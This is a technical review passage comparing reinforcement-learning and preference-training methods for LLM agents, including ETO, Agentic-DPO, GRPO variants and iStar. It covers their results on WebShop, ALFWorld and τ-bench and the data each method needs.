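ETO, a baseline in several of the experiments above, needs no reward model because the environment scores every attempt. In *Trial and Error*, Song, Yin and colleagues (2024) first fine-tune an agent on expert trajectories, then let it attempt each training task once. They pair each attempt with the expert's, mark the one with the higher final score as chosen, and discard ties. After training on these pairs with DPO, the agent can make new attempts for another round.

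With Llama 2 7B, ETO raised the average score from 63.1 to 67.4 on WebShop and from 53.0 to 65.0 on new ScienceWorld tasks. Adding the agent's own successes to SFT raised the scores only to 63.6 and 54.3, which suggests that ETO benefited from the agent's failures. But ETO stopped helping after two rounds in these environments and after one in ALFWorld. Song and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since every round uses the same tasks and expert trajectories.

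ETO also depends on a reasonably competent starting agent. Without expert data, it lowered the untuned model's WebShop score from 17.9 to 12.5, so an agent evidently learns little about how to succeed from comparing two bad attempts. Fine-tuning on the model's own successful attempts raised the score to 48.4, and applying ETO afterwards raised it to 51.2.

Later results on harder tasks are mixed. In CSO's experiments, the gain over SFT on GAIA was only three points. In another test, on customer-service tasks, there was no average gain over SFT with a 9-billion-parameter model, and results varied widely between training runs.

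### Using the policy's likely mistakes

That second test comes from Chen and Yuille (2026), in *Agentic-DPO*, whose own method needs neither a final score nor a reward model. It works through each step of an expert trajectory:

1. The current policy proposes four actions for the situation the expert was in.
2. A program discards any that amount to the expert's action, such as the same tool call with its arguments in a different order.
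3. The most probable remaining action becomes the rejected one, and the expert's action becomes the chosen one.
4. Training uses a DPO loss plus an imitation term on the expert's action.

The agent never carries out its proposals, so training requires no environment. The method also produces harder negatives than EPO's random swaps, because its negatives are mistakes the policy is likely to make. As with EPO, though, a different action that would have worked just as well counts as a mistake.

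Chen and Yuille also write each trajectory in several formats, so that the model learns which action to choose, not just how to write it. The table shows how much this contributes. StableToolBench tests calls to software tools, and in τ-bench the agent serves simulated shop customers. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same task.

| Training | StableToolBench, 2B model | τ-bench, 9B model |
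|---|---|---|
| SFT | 57.1% | 21.7% |
| SFT with several formats | 83.4% | 23.8% |
| GRPO | 85.0% | 40.0% |
| Agentic-DPO | 90.9% | 41.4% |

Most of the gain on StableToolBench came from the formats, while nearly all of the gain on τ-bench came from the preference stage. That stage matched GRPO, and its training steps took 1.6 times as long as SFT steps, compared with 13.6 times for GRPO.

The imitation term is essential. Without it, the 2B model's StableToolBench accuracy was 72.5%, lower than with SFT on several formats. Chen and Yuille prove that, at the start of training, comparing the expert's action with samples from the policy moves the policy, on average, in the same direction as SFT. Some of the gain may therefore come from further imitation, and a run with the same number of extra SFT steps would show how much.

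Agentic-DPO takes every chosen action from an expert, so it could train on EPO's annotated tasks but not on its unannotated ones. Its training data also covers only situations that the expert reached. If the agent enters the wrong room, the data may contain no example of how to get back.

### Comparing attempts in groups

GRPO starts from several attempts at the same task. If attempt *i* has a final score *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

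$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes actions more likely if they come from attempts with positive advantages, and less likely otherwise. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The group's average replaces a learned scorer.

If all eight attempts at a task fail, GRPO gives each an advantage of zero, and the agent learns nothing from the task. For an agent with a 5% success rate, this happens about two thirds of the time. GRPO also gives every action in an attempt the same credit.

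Newer methods extract more detail from the same attempts. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) builds on GraphGPO, which uses the transitions shared by several attempts to credit each step separately. The paper's method, MCGPO, looks for two attempts that reached the same situation with the same progress but then took different actions. It forms a preference pair from the two actions, using the outcomes of other attempts to decide which is better, and gives more weight to pairs with more evidence.

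Progress matters because an agent can see the same view with different work left to do. It may stand empty-handed at the same countertop before and after moving the first of two objects, and the best next action is different each time.

The table shows success rates with Qwen2.5 7B.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.6 | 66.1 |
| GraphGPO | 94.8 | 80.7 |
| MCGPO | 96.3 | 81.2 |

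The GRPO figures come from earlier work, and Peng and colleagues measured 85.4% for GRPO in ALFWorld, so the true gap may be smaller. The preference pairs added little here, but they added four to five points in WebShop with two newer models. In WebShop, MCGPO also tracks progress with information from the shop's scoring program, such as which product attributes match, so it uses more than the final outcome.

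These results show that an agent can nearly solve the text version of ALFWorld without a trained reward model, but training it takes many attempts. Zhang and colleagues used 32,000, from 250 updates with 16 tasks each and eight attempts per task.

HiPER, the method of Peng and colleagues, goes further than EPO by learning subgoals without annotations. At each turn, the agent keeps its current subgoal or writes a new one, then chooses an action. HiPER reached 97.4% in ALFWorld and 83.3% in WebShop. It does train a second model, a critic that predicts future reward, but the critic learns from the agent's own attempts and needs no annotated subgoals.

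### Training a step reward alongside the policy

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces iStar, which combines group comparisons with a learned scorer. The agent attempts each task several times, and the final scores divide the attempts into good and bad. A second language model trains on pairs of these attempts with DPO. This model's reward for a step is the same log-probability ratio as in AgentRM's implicit scorer, but the reference model is the policy's previous version. The policy then learns from the sum of two advantages, one for the whole attempt and one for the step.

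The scorer keeps training on new attempts, so its labels have less time to go out of date. It needs a score for each attempt and enough memory for a second model, but no annotated solutions.

Liu and colleagues compared iStar with RLOO, another group-based method that uses only final scores. iStar raised the success rate from 77.4% to 86.5% in WebShop and from 86.3% to 91.7% in VisualSokoban, where the agent pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

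It is less clear whether the learned scorer is needed. GiGPO, which trains no scorer and instead compares steps taken from identical states, reached 84.1% in WebShop, a difference from the scorer-based method that is within the variation between runs. The scorer's advantage is more convincing in VisualSokoban, where GiGPO reached only 85.9%. A comparison with MCGPO's WebShop result would be misleading, because Liu and colleagues report the best evaluation during training, while Zhang and colleagues average the last five evaluations.

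iStar also works when no program can check the outcome, provided that something else supplies a score. In SOTOPIA, two agents hold a conversation in which each has a private goal, and GPT-4o rates how well they achieve it on a scale from 0 to 10. With Llama 3.1 8B, iStar raised the average rating in difficult scenarios from 7.92 to 8.06 when the agent talked to a copy of itself, and from 6.68 to 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o. The paper calls these gains of 14% and 48%, but they are gains of 0.14 and 0.48 points, or about 2% and 7%.

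### Choosing only at run time

Developers can also leave the policy unchanged and use a reward model only to choose among its candidates, as ARMAP does. This works even when they can't fine-tune the policy, and a scoring error affects only one task instead of being trained into the policy. But the policy never improves, and the agent has to generate several candidates for every new task.

The benefit also depends on how varied the candidates are. When Song and colleagues used the true score to pick the best of ten WebShop attempts, the average rose only from 63.1 to 63.8, well below the 67.4 from training with ETO. No reward model could have chosen better from those ten attempts. AgentRM's much larger gains in ALFWorld show that other policies produce more useful variety.

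Running ten attempts instead of one adds nine attempts per task. After about 3,600 tasks, these extra attempts would exceed the 32,000 used in MCGPO's training, so a developer with many tasks may need fewer attempts overall if they train the policy.

### Conditions that favour each method

The table lists what each method needs in order to train the policy.

| Method | Final score for each attempt | Annotated solutions | Complete attempts during training |
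|---|---|---|---|
| EPO (subgoals) | no | for some tasks | none, but the agent explores each room |
| ETO | yes | for every task | one per task in each round |
| Agentic-DPO | no | for every task | none |
| Group-based reinforcement learning | yes | none | several per task in each update |
| iStar | yes, or a judge's rating | none | several per task in each update |

If a program can check outcomes reliably, the results in ALFWorld and WebShop favour group-based reinforcement learning, and iStar is worth trying when a single bad step can ruin an attempt. Without such a check, a developer who has an annotated solution for every task can use Agentic-DPO. A separate reward model is most useful when many tasks have neither a reliable check nor an annotated solution.

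Group-based methods repeat each task from the same starting point. This is easy in a simulator but impractical when actions can't be undone, such as purchases from a real shop. In those settings, it makes more sense to train on recorded data and score proposed actions before the agent carries one out. EPO's exploration of each room would also need limits.

If a household robot took two minutes per attempt, 32,000 attempts would take 44 days without a break, not counting the time to reset the kitchen between attempts. In that case, even a mediocre reward model could be worthwhile if it let the developer skip most of the runs. In a fast text game, running the same number of attempts is practical.

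With enough annotated solutions, SFT may leave little for later stages to improve. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained a model to diagnose faults in simulated AI training runs. SFT on 1,200 solutions raised its score on the hard tasks from 0.31 to 0.79 out of 1. Adding GRPO brought no detectable gain on familiar kinds of task and only 0.33 points out of 100 on unfamiliar ones. Most of the remaining errors were the same in every sample, so there were few differences between samples for GRPO to learn from. A reward model that ranks the policy's own proposals would face the same problem.

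Reinforcement learning is the natural choice when there are few annotated solutions but a reliable final score, provided that the starting agent sometimes succeeds. Without such a score, EPO's approach becomes attractive, but its reward model also has little to learn from. A developer could set aside some of the annotated tasks and check whether the reward model chooses better subgoals than those in the SFT policy's first answer. If it doesn't, the money would be better spent on more annotations.
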